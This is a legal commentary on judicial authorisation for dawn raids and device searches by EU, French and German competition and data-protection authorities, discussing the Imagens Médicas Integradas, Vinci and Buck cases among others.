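In a second opinion on 23 October 2025, Advocate General Medina again concluded that the authority did not need a judge's prior approval. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Dawn raids* (2025), Medina distinguished *Landeck* because competition officials look for information about businesses, and so usually affect individuals only incidentally, and because work emails reveal much less about someone's daily life than a private phone does. Medina would have required a judge's approval only when officials seize emails at a private home or seize them to incriminate an individual under criminal law.

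This conclusion depended on detailed safeguards. The authority needs a reasoned decision, based on reasonable suspicion, that precisely defines the subject and period of the investigation. Officials must choose search keywords that fit that subject. Company representatives must be present while officials select documents and be able to see the provisional selection and object to irrelevant or sensitive material. The authority must then anonymise irrelevant personal data in the documents it keeps, store the documents securely and eventually delete them. Its data protection officer must be able to check all this independently.

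Medina thought authorities would have "sufficient incentive" to follow these rules, because a breach could invalidate some or all of the procedure. Van Bael & Bellis found it hard to imagine a data protection breach having that effect in a typical European Commission inspection, and thought courts were more likely to exclude particular documents. If so, the incentive is weaker than Medina assumed, though excluding an important email could still ruin a case.

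### Business emails: no warrant, but full review afterwards

On 16 July 2026, the Grand Chamber held that emails between employees and managers on a company's own messaging system are "communications" under Article 7 of the Charter, even if they are only about work or the employer bans private use of the system. Article 8 of the Charter also applies, because emails and their traffic data can contain personal data.

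The Court of Justice's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) summarises how the Court then assessed the seizures against the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. The seizures had a basis in Portuguese competition law. They respected the essence of the rights because officials generally did not have unlimited access to personal data and could use what they found only to identify anticompetitive conduct. They served the general interest in undistorted competition, and no less intrusive method would have worked as well.

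The Court found the seizures proportionate even without a judge's approval, for two reasons. Competition authorities generally have procedures to keep the data they seize secure and confidential, and EU competition law does not require a court to authorise inspections of business premises in advance. The second reason is weak on its own, because ordinary legislation cannot settle what the Charter requires. The argument depends on the Court's added condition that national law must strictly limit the authority's powers and provide adequate safeguards, such as effective review by a court afterwards.

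According to Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2026), the authority must have reasonable suspicions, give reasons for the inspection, and use keywords that fit the subject of the investigation. This leaves little room for copying whole mailboxes, the practice at issue in the French case *Vinci*. The reviewing court must be able to examine whether the inspection and seizure were lawful and necessary, provide appropriate redress, and assess whether the evidence is admissible.

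The employees themselves must have access to this review, whereas in *Delta Pekárny* only the company had complained. They may now need their own lawyers, since their interests can differ from the company's. For example, a company that wants to cooperate with the authority may be willing to hand over messages that a manager would rather keep private.

The prosecutor's role helped Portugal's case only to a limited extent. The Court described the prosecutor's office as an independent judicial authority whose approval could help control the appropriateness, length and scope of an inspection. But the prosecutor is not a court, as Macfarlanes points out, so full review afterwards was still essential.

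All of this assumes that the authority already suspects someone of an infringement. The Court did not decide whether officials could copy emails on the same terms during a routine check, such as the tax audits in *Italgomme*.

### Phones and laptops that employees own

The Court raised the subject of employees' devices without being asked, because the officials might have gained access to phones, computers or storage media belonging to managers and employees. These are often mixed-use devices, used for both work and private life. The Court applied its reasoning from *Landeck* that opening such a device may be a serious or even particularly serious interference. If it is, a court or an independent administrative body must review the access before it takes place.

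This reservation appears only in the Court's reasoning, not in the operative part (the formal ruling at the end of the judgment). Macfarlanes still expects later judgments to follow it because it is a clear statement from the Grand Chamber.

It is less clear which devices the reservation covers. The Court referred to devices "belonging to" managers and employees, and did not discuss a phone that the company owns but an employee also uses privately. Van Bael & Bellis assume that such a phone falls under the same rule as work emails, so later review would be enough. In *Beyond or within reach* (2026), Freshfields treats the question as open but thinks these phones arguably deserve similar protection to an employee's own. In *Privacy at risk in Czech dawn raids* (2026), Schoenherr argues that the presence of sensitive private data matters, not who owns the device.

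The Court's reasons support Schoenherr's view, although its wording favours Van Bael & Bellis. A phone holds the same photographs and private messages whether the employee or the employer paid for it. To avoid the risk of losing its evidence, an authority should probably obtain prior review for both kinds of phone, at least where the company allows private use.

### Who is independent enough to approve access

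Under *Landeck*, the reviewing body must have the powers to balance the investigation fairly against the rights of the people whose data officials want to see. Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice requires prior authorisation for access to personal devices* (2026) infers from earlier case law that the body must be able to refuse or restrict access and must act objectively and impartially.

A public prosecutor may fail this test. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the Court of Justice held that Estonia's prosecution service could not authorise access to phone data. The service had a legal duty to act independently and to consider evidence in a suspect's favour, but the Court noted that its pre-trial work still aimed to gather evidence and prepare for court proceedings, according to Courthouse News.

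Portugal can argue that its position is different, because in these cases the competition authority ran the investigation and the prosecutor only authorised the inspections. But the Court praised the prosecutor's independence when discussing inspections and email seizures in general, not access to employees' devices. Freshfields notes that the Portuguese court must now decide whether a court should have given the authorisation and, if so, whether the evidence is admissible.

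The competition authority almost certainly cannot be the independent body. Schoenherr argues that approval by the head of the Czech authority would not be enough, because the reviewer must be independent of both the institution and the investigation. This must be right, since prior review would achieve little if investigators could approve their own requests.

### Handling a device before anyone has opened it

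Inspectors who find a laptop on a desk may not know who owns it, and cannot tell whether it contains private data until they look. The Court therefore lets officials seal the device and wait for the review before they access the data. They do not need approval for the device before they arrive, as Clifford Chance points out, so the visit can still be a surprise. Sealing also makes it harder to rely on the exception for urgent cases, because files on a sealed laptop are hard to delete.

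It is unclear whether an authority could instead obtain blanket permission before the visit to open any personal device it finds. Clifford Chance thinks not, because the reviewing body cannot protect people's rights if it does not know who they are or what data officials want. Schoenherr's *ECJ strengthens protection of fundamental rights in Antitrust investigations* (2026) argues similarly that in Austria, where a court already has to approve inspections, the authority must now specify which data it wants, from which identified person, to what extent and for what purpose. It adds that ordinary inspection applications do not contain this information.

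Officials could provide most of these details without opening the device. They can usually find out whose phone it is, what that person does at the company, and which period and contacts are relevant to the suspicion. The reviewing body could then allow a search limited to messages with those contacts during that period.

Van Bael & Bellis expect that some authorities may search devices on the spot instead of seizing them. They also think the judgment does not require the European Commission to change its methods, because its inspectors do not normally seize devices. This second view seems too optimistic, because the Court was concerned with access to the data, which is the same whether an official reads someone's messages at their desk or in a laboratory. In *Landeck*, even an unsuccessful attempt to unlock a phone counted as processing personal data. According to Clifford Chance, the Commission's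 guidance lets inspectors search personal devices on the premises if people use them for business, so the Commission probably does need to change its methods.

### How lawyers and authorities have responded

Arthur Cox (2026) expected competition authorities to welcome the judgment because it confirmed that they can seize business emails without a court order. Hirst (2026), in *EU judges back antitrust enforcers' seizure of emails*, thought the reservation about personal devices could make them less pleased with it.

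Czech law, for example, changed after *Delta Pekárny* to let companies challenge an inspection in a separate court action, according to Schoenherr. The firm says this should be enough for business emails, but the country has no procedure for prior review of employees' devices. Schoenherr concludes that the authority must stop opening these devices for now, and that evidence from earlier searches is "most likely unlawful". Companies can rely on the judgment in pending cases because it interprets existing law, but whether they get the evidence excluded will depend on the facts and on national rules.

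Authorities may also be able to obtain some of the same messages by demanding them. In *Vivendi/Lagardère*, the General Court recently held that the Commission could demand data from any personal device used at least once for business. The court relied on later judicial review and did not mention prior authorisation. Clifford Chance suggests that inspections face stricter rules because they are more intrusive. In *Vivendi*, employees could first check their data and redact private material, whereas inspectors can read anything potentially relevant on a device.

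The judgment may affect other regulators too. Freshfields points out that the Charter also binds national authorities when they apply EU rules on tax, customs, financial markets, sanctions or data protection, so business emails have the same basic protection in those investigations. But each power needs its own proportionality assessment, and the Court has not decided whether those regulators may seize emails without a judge's approval.

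## France: when a judge must authorise a search of business premises

French law requires more than the Court of Justice did in *Imagens Médicas Integradas*. Under Article L450-4 of the French Commercial Code, officials need a judge's order before they can search a company's offices for evidence of a competition infringement, even if they only want business emails. Article L450-3 also gives them a lighter power to visit a company and ask for documents without a judge's order.

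### Visits without a judge

Under *Article L450-3*, as published online by French Business Law, officials may enter any business premises between 8 am and 8 pm, and at other hours if the premises are open to the public or if production or sales are under way. They can demand business documents of any kind, copy them and ask for explanations. They can also access software and stored data, and ask for the data in a readable form. They need a judge's authorisation only if someone also lives on the premises and the occupier objects.

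Officials do not have to suspect the company of anything, but they may not search. They have to ask for what they want, and cannot use force if the company refuses. A company that refuses risks prosecution for obstruction, which carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

This division works better for paper than for computers. An official who asks for paper documents sees only what the company hands over, but one with access to its stored data can read much more. At some point using that access becomes a search, but the article does not define that point.

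The Strasbourg Court would almost certainly treat such a visit as an interference, since much milder penalties were enough in *Italgomme*. Article L450-3 does not require written reasons for each visit or provide a separate appeal. French courts can exclude evidence if officials hid the purpose of their inquiry, but a company normally has to wait for the main case to request this. That looks like one of the weaknesses the Court found in Italy. The Strasbourg judgments on modern French competition searches all concern Article L450-4, so it is uncertain whether Article L450-3 would satisfy the Court.

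### How officials obtain a search order

Officials can search premises under Article L450-4 only as part of an investigation requested by the European Commission, the economics minister or the general rapporteur, who heads investigations at France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. They apply to the liberty and custody judge (*juge des libertés et de la détention*). According to French Business Law's *Article L450-4 of the French Commercial Code*, the application must include all the information the applicant has that could justify the search, and the judge must check that the application is well founded. If officials want to catch an infringement in progress, the application need only include evidence from which the judge can presume that the infringement exists.

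The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Vinci Construction et GTM Génie Civil et Services c. France* (2015) describes a good example of such an order. On 3 October 2007 the economics ministry's competition department, the DGCCRF, asked a Paris judge for permission to search several construction companies that it suspected of colluding over contracts to renovate public hospitals. The judge signed the order two days later. In 15 pages of reasons, the judge listed the ministry's evidence, found that the ministry had apparently obtained it lawfully, and pointed out anomalies in the companies' bids. The order covered only the premises of the companies it named, and only their work on healthcare buildings.

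This kind of order would have met the main objection in *Colas Est*, where officials alone decided whom to raid and on what scale. It also rules out routine checks, because a judge cannot presume an infringement from an application that contains no evidence of one.

### What happens during the search

Officials may not begin a search before 6 am or after 9 pm, but they may continue one into the night. In one search, authorised by a judge in Créteil on 17 June 2022, officials closed their report at 2:04 am on 24 June, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Ordonnance du 05 Avril 2023* (2023).

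The company first learns of the order when officials hand over a copy at the door. The order must state that the company may call a lawyer, but officials do not have to wait for the lawyer to arrive. Under French Business Law's *Article R450-2*, it must also state how to appeal and by when. The occupier or a representative attends the search, and if neither can, a police officer finds two independent witnesses.

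A police officer must be present at every site. The Court of Cassation held in 1996 that these officers represent the court that authorised the search, and that their task is to protect professional secrecy and the rights of the defence. They keep the judge informed, and the judge may visit the premises and suspend or stop the search at any time.

However, a company cannot require the judge to intervene. According to the law firm Soulier Avocats, in March 2016 the Court of Cassation refused to treat a judge's failure to hear a company's complaints during a search as a reason to annul the search. The judge's power to stop a search therefore protects the company only if the police officer reports the problem or the judge chooses to intervene.

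Before officials seize a document, only they, the occupier or its representatives, the police officer and any European Commission staff involved may read it. Officials may seize data media and the means of decrypting them, and may seal rooms and files during the visit. They must draw up an inventory on the spot and give the company a copy.

The Court of Cassation has accepted inventories of electronic files that list only file names, as long as the company also receives a copy of the files. It has also let officials take a document that is only partly useful to the investigation. In a 2011 case, it accepted a lower judge's finding that several employees' mailboxes could not be divided, so officials could take them whole.

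The European Commission's method is more selective. Since 2013 its inspectors have copied data to their own equipment, searched it by keyword at the company's premises and kept only the relevant files. If they run out of time, they put the remaining data in a sealed envelope and invite the company to attend when they open it. The construction companies in *Vinci* cited this practice to argue that French officials could have been more selective.

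French searches may also need to change because of the Court of Justice's ruling on employees' own phones. The liberty and custody judge can provide the prior review that the ruling requires, but an order that names companies and a sector, like the one in *Vinci*, does not identify whose phone officials may open or what they may look for on it. If Schoenherr is right that Austrian applications must now include these details, French ones probably must too.

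### The two appeals

A company can appeal against the judge's order, the way officials carried out the search, or both. Either appeal goes to the first president of the regional court of appeal, and then to the Court of Cassation.

The company can appeal against the order within ten days of receiving it, and against the conduct of the search within ten days of receiving the report and inventory. People who were not searched but are implicated by the seized documents can also appeal against the conduct of the search. Their ten days start when they are notified of the report and inventory, or at the latest when the authority sends out its formal charges. If the judge refuses an order, the competition authority or the minister may appeal.

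Neither appeal stops the investigation. In *Vinci*, the companies complained that officials could read the seized documents and form an opinion long before a court annulled the seizure. They added that the authority could then use what it had learned to open a different case on its own initiative. The French government replied that officials could not use unlawfully seized documents as evidence in any case, and that suspending every investigation during an appeal would prolong the uncertainty for companies. This reply does not address the leads that officials may find in the documents.

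### How Strasbourg created the appeals

Companies gained these appeals in 2008. Before then, they could challenge the order only in the Court of Cassation, which rules on points of law and does not re-examine the facts.

In *Affaire Ravon et autres c. France* (2008), a case about tax searches, the European Court of Human Rights held that France's safeguards did not satisfy the right to a fair trial under Article 6, because the people searched could not obtain a review of both the facts and the law. A judge had authorised the searches, but without hearing the people searched. The Court gave little weight to the judge's power to stop a search, because the occupiers had no practical way to reach the judge during it. The 2016 ruling that a company cannot demand the judge's intervention suggests that this power remains a weak safeguard, although companies now have proper appeals afterwards.

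The Council of Europe's *Case of Ravon and Others and 3 Other Cases against France* (2012) deals with how France carried out the *Ravon* judgment and three others on the same problem.

France reacted within months. The French legal journal Petites Affiches (2017) explains that a law of 4 August 2008 reformed tax searches, and an ordinance of 13 November did the same for competition searches. Some taxpayers still argued that the new tax procedure violated the right to an effective remedy and the inviolability of the home, but the Constitutional Council upheld the procedure, according to its *Commentaire Décision n° 2010-19/27 QPC du 30 juillet 2010* (2010).

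Companies searched under the old competition rules also complained to the Strasbourg court. In *Canal Plus* and *Primagaz*, both decided on 21 December 2010, the Court found the same breach of Article 6. France had by then given such companies a transitional appeal, but they could use it only after the competition authority had decided the main case and they had challenged that decision. The Court required a review that a company could be certain to get within a reasonable time.

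In *Canal Plus* the Court found no breach of Article 8. It considered the search proportionate because the officials were looking for evidence of anticompetitive practices under a judge's order, and French law provided safeguards. But it found a breach of Article 6 because the company could not get the order properly reviewed.

### Whole mailboxes and lawyers' letters

The safeguards that were sufficient in *Canal Plus* failed in *Vinci* because the judge did not apply them to the documents officials had taken.

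Officials searched the premises of Vinci Construction and GTM on 23 October 2007. They seized many computer files and some employees' entire mailboxes. The companies complained that most of the material was unrelated to hospital contracts and that some of it was confidential correspondence with their lawyers. The government said about ten messages were private or legally protected.

French courts had changed the rule on seizing lawyers' letters several times. In the 1990s officials could seize them only if they could help show that the lawyer had taken part in the offence. In December 2006 the Court of Cassation's criminal chamber narrowed the protection to letters connected with the rights of the defence. The judge who heard the two companies' complaints in September 2008 went further, holding that officials could seize even protected letters as long as they kept them secret from other people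 present at the search. The Court of Cassation dismissed the companies' appeals in 2010 because the companies had not identified any letter connected with their defence.

The European Court of Human Rights did not accept that the seizures had been "massive and indiscriminate". Officials had tried to limit their search, and had given the companies a copy of the files and an inventory with each file's name, origin and digital fingerprint. But the companies could not read the documents or object to their seizure during the search, so they needed an effective review afterwards that could lead to the return of documents or the deletion of copies.

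The Court said in paragraph 79 that if a company identifies particular documents and gives reasons why they are irrelevant or legally protected, the reviewing judge must examine them and decide whether seizing them was proportionate. The French judge had accepted that a lawyer's letter might be among the files, but had checked only whether officials had followed the formal procedure. The Court unanimously found a breach of Article 8.

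The Court awarded each company €15,000 in costs and nothing for the harm done to it. By then French case law had improved. In April 2013 the Court of Cassation held that the appeal judge must check whether disputed files are protected, and must annul the seizure if they are. It reasoned that seizing a protected letter breaches secrecy even if officials never read it. That November it added that the seizure of a few protected letters does not make the seizure of everything else unlawful.

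*Janssen-Cilag* was a test of the new appeal. Officials searched the pharmaceutical company's premises on 5 and 6 May 2009, and the company appealed on 18 May. Nine months later the first president of the Versailles court of appeal annulled the seizure of three files, because their relevance could not be checked from the inventory or the report, but left the rest of the search in place. The company complained to the European Court of Human Rights, where a committee of three judges rejected its application as manifestly ill-founded, according to the Court's press release *Les visites domiciliaires et les saisies effectuées dans les locaux d’une société* (2017).

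The committee reached a different result mainly because three lawyers had attended the search and the French judge had properly examined the company's arguments. The lawyers could read at least some of the documents and object to their seizure. Janssen-Cilag had not identified any protected document that officials had wrongly taken, and the authority had agreed to return such documents.

This means the company has to find the protected letters. That seems fair where it has a copy of everything officials took, since it knows who its lawyers are and can search for their names. The task is much easier than the one Lithuania's Competition Council gave Kesko Senukai, which had seven days to say which of its emails were irrelevant. Even so, officials may read a letter before the company can get it back. A commentary on Mondaq advises companies to mark lawyers' letters as privileged routinely, well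 before any search.

### Do judges sign what the authority has drafted?

French lawyers have long complained that officials attach a draft order to their application and that the judge simply signs it. If so, the warrant protects companies much less than the Commercial Code suggests. The complaint is plausible given that the judge in *Vinci* signed 15 pages of detailed reasons two days after receiving the application. The judge may well have started from someone else's text, although the two companies did not argue this in Strasbourg.

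The Court of Cassation has answered this complaint by treating the reasons in an order as the judge's own once the judge has signed it. It has also refused to infer that a judge cannot have read the supporting documents just because there were many of them. This is a weak reply to the complaint, because it settles who is legally responsible for the text but doesn't show a company whether the judge questioned it.

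In a concurring opinion in *Vinci*, Judge Zupančič, joined by Judge De Gaetano, explained why this risk is real. They wrote that the authorising judge must have concrete information before the search, not just the investigators' intuition. Otherwise, in their view, the police are really making the decision and there is no judicial protection. They were discussing the standard of suspicion, but the same is true when a judge has the evidence and does not look at it.

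On appeal, the first president can reconsider the whole application, this time after hearing the company, and sometimes disagrees with the first judge. In one case, an appeal judge rejected the general rapporteur's application to search the publishers of the newspapers *Le Parisien* and *L'Équipe*, and ordered the return of everything seized (Cour de cassation, 2012). The general rapporteur then challenged that decision in the Cour de cassation.

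Copying wording from the applicant's draft therefore does not in itself invalidate a judge's authorisation. A draft can help a busy judge by setting out the evidence in order. But an appeal comes only after the search, so if the first judge does not examine the application, the French system in practice provides only later review, although that review is fairly good.

### The graphics card search

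The competition authority has used Article L450-4 against at least one company in the AI hardware business. On 27 September 2023 the Autorité de la concurrence (2023) announced that its investigators had searched a company's premises the day before. It suspected the company of anticompetitive practices in the graphics card sector. Graphics cards contain the type of chip that developers use to train AI models.

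The Autorité de la concurrence said that a liberty and custody judge had authorised the search, and linked the search to its earlier work on competition in cloud computing. It did not name the company, and stressed that a search does not presuppose an infringement. SiliconANGLE's *French antitrust regulator reportedly raids Nvidia's local offices* (2023) reports that the Wall Street Journal identified the company as Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips.

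If officials delivered the order on the day of the search, the company had until about 6 October to appeal against it. No court ruling on the search appears to be public, and neither is the order, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence was or how closely the judge examined it.

The investigation has been slow. In July 2026 the general rapporteur, Umberto Berkani, told reporters that it was nearing its end but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Under the Commercial Code, the authority has up to six months after its decision becomes final to return what it seized. A company in this position could therefore be without its original documents for well over three years, unless it wins an appeal.

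### Data protection inspections: a judge only if the company objects

Between 6 am and 9 pm, inspectors from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, may enter premises where a company processes personal data, except any part that is a private home. They inform the public prosecutor beforehand, and they must tell the person in charge of the premises about the right to object. They need an order from the liberty and custody judge only if that person objects.

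An objection could give a company time to delete files. The law therefore lets the CNIL ask the judge to authorise a search in advance if the matter is urgent, the suspected facts are serious, or someone might destroy or hide documents. The company has no right to object to a search authorised this way.

Article 8 strongly influenced this system. In November 2009 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled CNIL penalties against two companies, Inter Confort and Pro Décor, because inspectors had not told them that they could object. It held that inspections of business premises without a judge's prior approval were acceptable only if the company knew it could object and so have a judge decide. The CNIL therefore needs no court application for most visits, and it can still arrive by surprise with a court order when it expects a company to destroy evidence.

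## Germany: the line between a search and an inspection visit

In Germany, whether officials need a judge's order depends mainly on what they have come to do, not on whether the company objects. They need an order to search an office, but a statute can let them inspect it without one.

The distinction between a search and an inspection visit comes from Article 13 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Paragraph 1 makes the home inviolable. Under paragraph 2, only a judge may order a search, but a statute may let other authorities order one when waiting for a judge would defeat its purpose (*Gefahr im Verzug*, or "danger in delay"). Paragraph 7 covers other intrusions, such as entering a building without searching it. These don't require a judge, but they are allowed mainly to avert danger.

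### Inspections without a judge: the 1971 decision

Paragraph 7 is hard to reconcile with ordinary business regulation, because a food hygiene or workplace safety inspector usually comes to check a business, not to avert a particular danger. If offices and workshops counted as "homes", many routine inspections would be unconstitutional.

The Federal Constitutional Court (*Bundesverfassungsgericht*, or BVerfG) dealt with this problem on 13 October 1971, in a case about inspections by a chamber of crafts. In this decision, which lawyers cite as BVerfGE 32, 54, it held that Article 13 does protect business premises. It still takes that view, as the BVerfG confirmed in *1 BvR 1409/25* (2026), a case about a landscaping firm. But it also reasoned in 1971 that owners open their business premises to the outside world far more than their homes. It therefore allowed officials to enter and inspect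 business premises without a judge's order, on four conditions:

1. A specific statutory provision must authorise them to enter.
2. The entry and inspection must serve a permitted purpose and be necessary to achieve it.
3. The statute must make clear why officials may enter, what they may inspect and how far the inspection may go.
4. Officials may come only at times when the premises are normally open for business or in use.

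None of these conditions requires advance notice or suspicion, so a routine surprise visit is possible. The third condition is still demanding. Italy's tax law would probably have failed it, because the law let officials examine everything on the premises.

However, the 1971 conditions do not require officials to explain why they chose a particular company. They also do not guarantee the company a quick, binding decision during the visit. The Strasbourg Court asked Italy for both in *Italgomme*. A German power of entry, including any in the country's AI supervision statute, could therefore meet all four conditions and still fall short of Article 8.

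### When a visit becomes a search

In German law, officials carry out a search when they deliberately look for people, things or facts that the occupier does not want to reveal. Entering a room is not in itself a search. In *1 BvR 1113/85*, the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) considered a civil court's order that let an expert enter the home of someone not involved in the lawsuit. It held that the expert's entry was not a search, but that Article 13 of the Basic Law still applied and the civil court should normally have heard the occupiers first.

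An inspector who counts the machines in a workshop and reads the records the manager produces is not conducting a search. But if officials make the same visit to investigate an offence, they need a judge's order and cannot rely on an inspection power instead. In *1 BvR 2138/05*, the BVerfG ruled in 2007 on the case of a painter who had trained as a journeyman but lacked the qualifications to join the register of craft businesses. The question was whether the local chamber of crafts could use its right to enter and inspect business premises against someone who clearly could not be registered. The BVerfG partly upheld the painter's complaint and sent the case back to an administrative court in Würzburg.

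The second example comes from outside business regulation. Berlin police entered a man's room in refugee accommodation on 10 September 2019 to deport him, according to the complaint in *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2025) from GFF, a civil liberties group that supported his case. In a similar case from Baden-Württemberg, BVerwG's *Wohnungsbetretung zwecks Überstellung im Dublin III-Verfahren* (2023), the Federal Administrative Court had decided that the police entry was not a search. For the court, this depended on whether officers had to do any real searching once inside.

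The BVerfG rejected this approach on 30 September 2025. According to GFF (2026), it held that police need a search order before entering a room to look for someone they intend to deport, whatever they find when they open the door. Constitutional protection cannot depend on chance, such as whether the room is small enough to see at a glance.

That case concerned bedrooms, the only place where residents of such accommodation can retreat, so the BVerfG may be less strict about offices. But its reasoning makes it harder to argue that a visit was not a search because the officials had to do little. If they enter an office to find a file they believe the company is hiding, they should need a warrant even if the file turns out to be on a desk. Running their own keyword searches across a company's server also looks much more like a search than reading records that staff have opened for them.

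### How the competition authority obtains a search order

Germany's Competition Act (GWB) follows the same distinction. Section 59a is headed "Examination of Business Documents" and section 59b "Searches" in the English translation by the Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt). The office can order an examination itself, during normal business hours. For a search, it needs an order from a judge of the local court (*Amtsgericht*) in the district where it has its seat, Bonn.

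The order must state the legal basis, subject and purpose of the search, including the competition infringements the office suspects (Hartmann-Rüppel and Nagel, 2022). Officials may search without an order only in urgent cases. They must then record the facts that made the search urgent, so that a court can check them later.

The company can appeal to the regional court (*Landgericht*). The appeal has no fixed deadline, unlike in France, where the company has ten days, but it does not stop the search. If the appeal fails, the company normally cannot appeal further within the ordinary courts, which helps explain why so many disputes about search orders reach the BVerfG.

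An order also confines officials less tightly than its wording suggests, because the office can phone the court during the search to have the warrant extended or obtain another one, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025). Officials usually copy paper documents and portable data, and seize original folders, phones and laptops. They may also copy a whole server for examination in Bonn, where forensic experts can screen emails and recover deleted data. Staff generally do not have to help or answer questions unless officials summon them as witnesses, although since 2021 section 59b(3) has let the office request certain information from them.

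Officials can reach a judge quickly by phone, but a call leaves little time for questions. It could still be useful when they find an employee's personal phone, because it would partly meet the requirement for prior review in *Imagens Médicas Integradas*.

The government is also considering checks that need no visit. According to Noerr's *12th amendment to the German Competition Act*, a draft bill of 4 June 2026 would let the Federal Cartel Office analyse bidders' data from large public contracts for signs of collusion without any specific cause. Public bodies would have to report the data. The office could then use any suspicious patterns it found to apply for a search order.

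### Officials cannot simply declare a case urgent

The urgency exception could easily have undermined the warrant requirement, because evidence is nearly always at some risk. The BVerfG ruled on 20 February 2001 on a search that a public prosecutor had ordered without a judge's authorisation (BVerfGE 103, 142). The prosecutor suspected a man of warning two people that the police were tapping their phones in a drugs investigation. The man objected that the file did not show which facts had made the search urgent.

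The BVerfG read the exception narrowly. Officials must base their assessment of urgency on facts specific to the case, not on the general experience that suspects destroy evidence. Courts must be able to review that assessment fully.

Later decisions further limited when investigators may search without a judge's order. In *2 BvR 308/04*, the BVerfG held that investigators may not create urgency themselves by waiting until evidence is at risk, and that they must normally try to reach a judge first. A judge can also give an order orally, as the BVerfG explained in *2 BvR 2718/10* (2015), so the time needed to write one is not a good reason to search without it.

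The state must also make sure that judges are available. In *2 BvR 675/14*, which concerned a search in Rostock, the BVerfG held in 2019 that the state does not meet this duty if officials cannot reach an investigating judge between 6 and 10 am on Saturdays.

These rules make it hard to claim urgency for a planned inspection. An authority that chooses the date and books its staff in advance has time to apply to a court. It could more plausibly rely on the urgency exception if its inspectors arrived and saw someone deleting files.

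### Buck v Germany: a warrant over a speeding fine

The European Court of Human Rights found in *Buck v. Germany* (2005), as in *Niemietz*, that a search breached Article 8 even though a judge had approved it. The main reason in *Buck* was that the search was disproportionate to a very minor offence.

The authorities had fined Mr Buck's son 120 marks for driving a company car at 78 km/h where the limit was 50. At his trial on 12 March 1997, the son said that about 15 other people could have been driving. Mr Buck, who owned and managed the company, refused to give evidence against his son, as the law allowed. The next day he also declined to tell a police officer about his employees.

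That same day, the local court ordered a search of the company's premises and Mr Buck's home, both at the same address, for documents identifying the company's employees. Four officers searched at about 2 pm and took personnel files and records of working hours. They returned the originals the next day. Six days after the search, the court convicted the son after identifying him by comparing his passport photograph with the speed camera picture. There was no clear sign that it had used the seized files.

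The Strasbourg Court considered German law's general safeguards adequate. Except in urgent cases, only a judge could order a search, and the person affected could challenge the order afterwards. The BVerfG had established this second safeguard in *2 BvR 817/90* (1997), where it held that a court may not reject an appeal merely because the search is over. Mr Niemietz's appeal had failed on that ground before the ruling. Despite the ruling, the regional court rejected Mr Buck's appeal against the search order on the same ground three weeks later, in May 1997. The BVerfG declined to hear his case because it considered the order obviously lawful.

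The Strasbourg Court then assessed this search by considering how serious the offence was, what other evidence was available, how broad the order was, and how the search might affect the person's reputation. The offence was minor, and Mr Buck was not suspected of it. The photograph offered another way to identify the driver. The order did not explain why business records should be in his home. In a town of about 10,000 people, a police search was also likely to attract attention.

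The Court found a breach by four votes to three. It awarded Mr Buck €2,000 for costs and nothing for the harm to his reputation. The dissenters, including the German judge, Renate Jaeger, thought it reasonable to check the personnel files and the photograph at the same time, because nobody could know beforehand whether the photograph would be enough. They also thought Mr Buck could have avoided the search by answering the officer's questions.

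The dissenting judges had a point about the photograph, especially as the son had since grown a beard. But the majority's conclusion is still more convincing, because the fine was small and the search extended to a private home. The decision still allows officials to search a company over a regulatory offence if the suspected offence is serious enough to justify the intrusion.

### How precise a search order must be

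German judges must examine each application for a search order independently. In *2 BvR 27/04*, the BVerfG stressed that this order is not a formality and criticised a search order that contained no facts about the alleged offence. The judge has to describe the suspected offence and the evidence sought as precisely as the circumstances allow, so that officials know where to stop and the company can object if they go further.

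The BVerfG used to apply this strictly to business records. In 2012, it overturned an order that listed contracts of any kind, invoices, bank slips, accounts, diaries, letters and savings books, followed by "etc.", which covered almost every business document imaginable (*2 BvR 1345/08*). In 2017, it confirmed that companies' offices have this protection, and found an order inadequate because it did not describe the allegations concretely enough (*2 BvR 2551/12*).

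The BVerfG has since become more lenient in complex business cases. In November 2024, it held in *1 BvR 1085/24* that the constitution does not require reasons as detailed as the complainants demanded. The landscaping case of January 2026 went further.

Prosecutors suspected that firm of employing workers without registering them for social insurance. They had an anonymous tip, and in autumn 2023 a traffic check had found two unregistered workers in one of the company's vehicles. The managing director was a school pupil born in 2001, and the company's website listed her father as its technical head. A Freiburg court ordered a search for business records about the company's contracts and workers, without limiting the period.

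The BVerfG accepted this order. It said that judges should normally state when an offence took place, but that investigators often cannot do so early in a case about tax, business or organised crime. An order may leave out the period of the offence if the order as a whole makes clear what the judge meant to cover. Here the judge suspected offences throughout the company's existence, which began only in 2019. The BVerfG acknowledged that it had decided differently in 2012 and 2017.

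This makes sense for a four-year-old company, since a start date of July 2019 would have changed nothing, but it would be a poor argument for opening several decades of an older company's records. The BVerfG left some protection in place by treating proportionality separately, though it did not examine it in detail because the complainants had not raised it. The Strasbourg court considers an order's scope when it assesses proportionality, as it did in *Buck*, so an order precise enough for the BVerfG could still breach Article 8.

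The company's own complaint failed because its managing director had appealed to the lower courts only in her own name. The right to object to a search of the company's offices belonged to the company, and she could not rely on it just because she ran the business.

### Weak suspicion, lawyers and journalists

In two decisions in 2025, the BVerfG was more critical of the evidence behind a search. One of them, *1 BvR 398/24*, concerned a Hamburg lawyer who had sued a former client for about €26,000 in fees. The client accused him of attempted fraud, relying mainly on a witness whose accounts contradicted each other. A judge ordered a search of the lawyer's firm without discussing proportionality, and officers took a computer.

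The lawyer's complaint was inadmissible because he had not shown that he had first used every available remedy, but the BVerfG still considered the search probably disproportionate. The suspicion was weak and the alleged offence not especially serious. The lawyer already knew about the investigation, so officers were unlikely to find incriminating papers. The order was not limited to the former client's file, so the search could expose other clients' confidential data. The BVerfG also considered the file from the fee dispute necessary to assess the suspicion properly, and investigators could have obtained it before the search.

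In *1 BvR 259/24* (2025), the BVerfG found that a search of a radio editor's premises had violated broadcasting freedom. Investigators suspected the editor of supporting a banned association through an online article but had only vague indications that the association still existed.

Both cases involved professions with extra protection, so an ordinary company cannot assume that judges would examine a search of its offices as strictly. But any company that could have supplied the same records on request can still argue that the authorities should have tried less intrusive methods first.

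### Volkswagen and Jones Day

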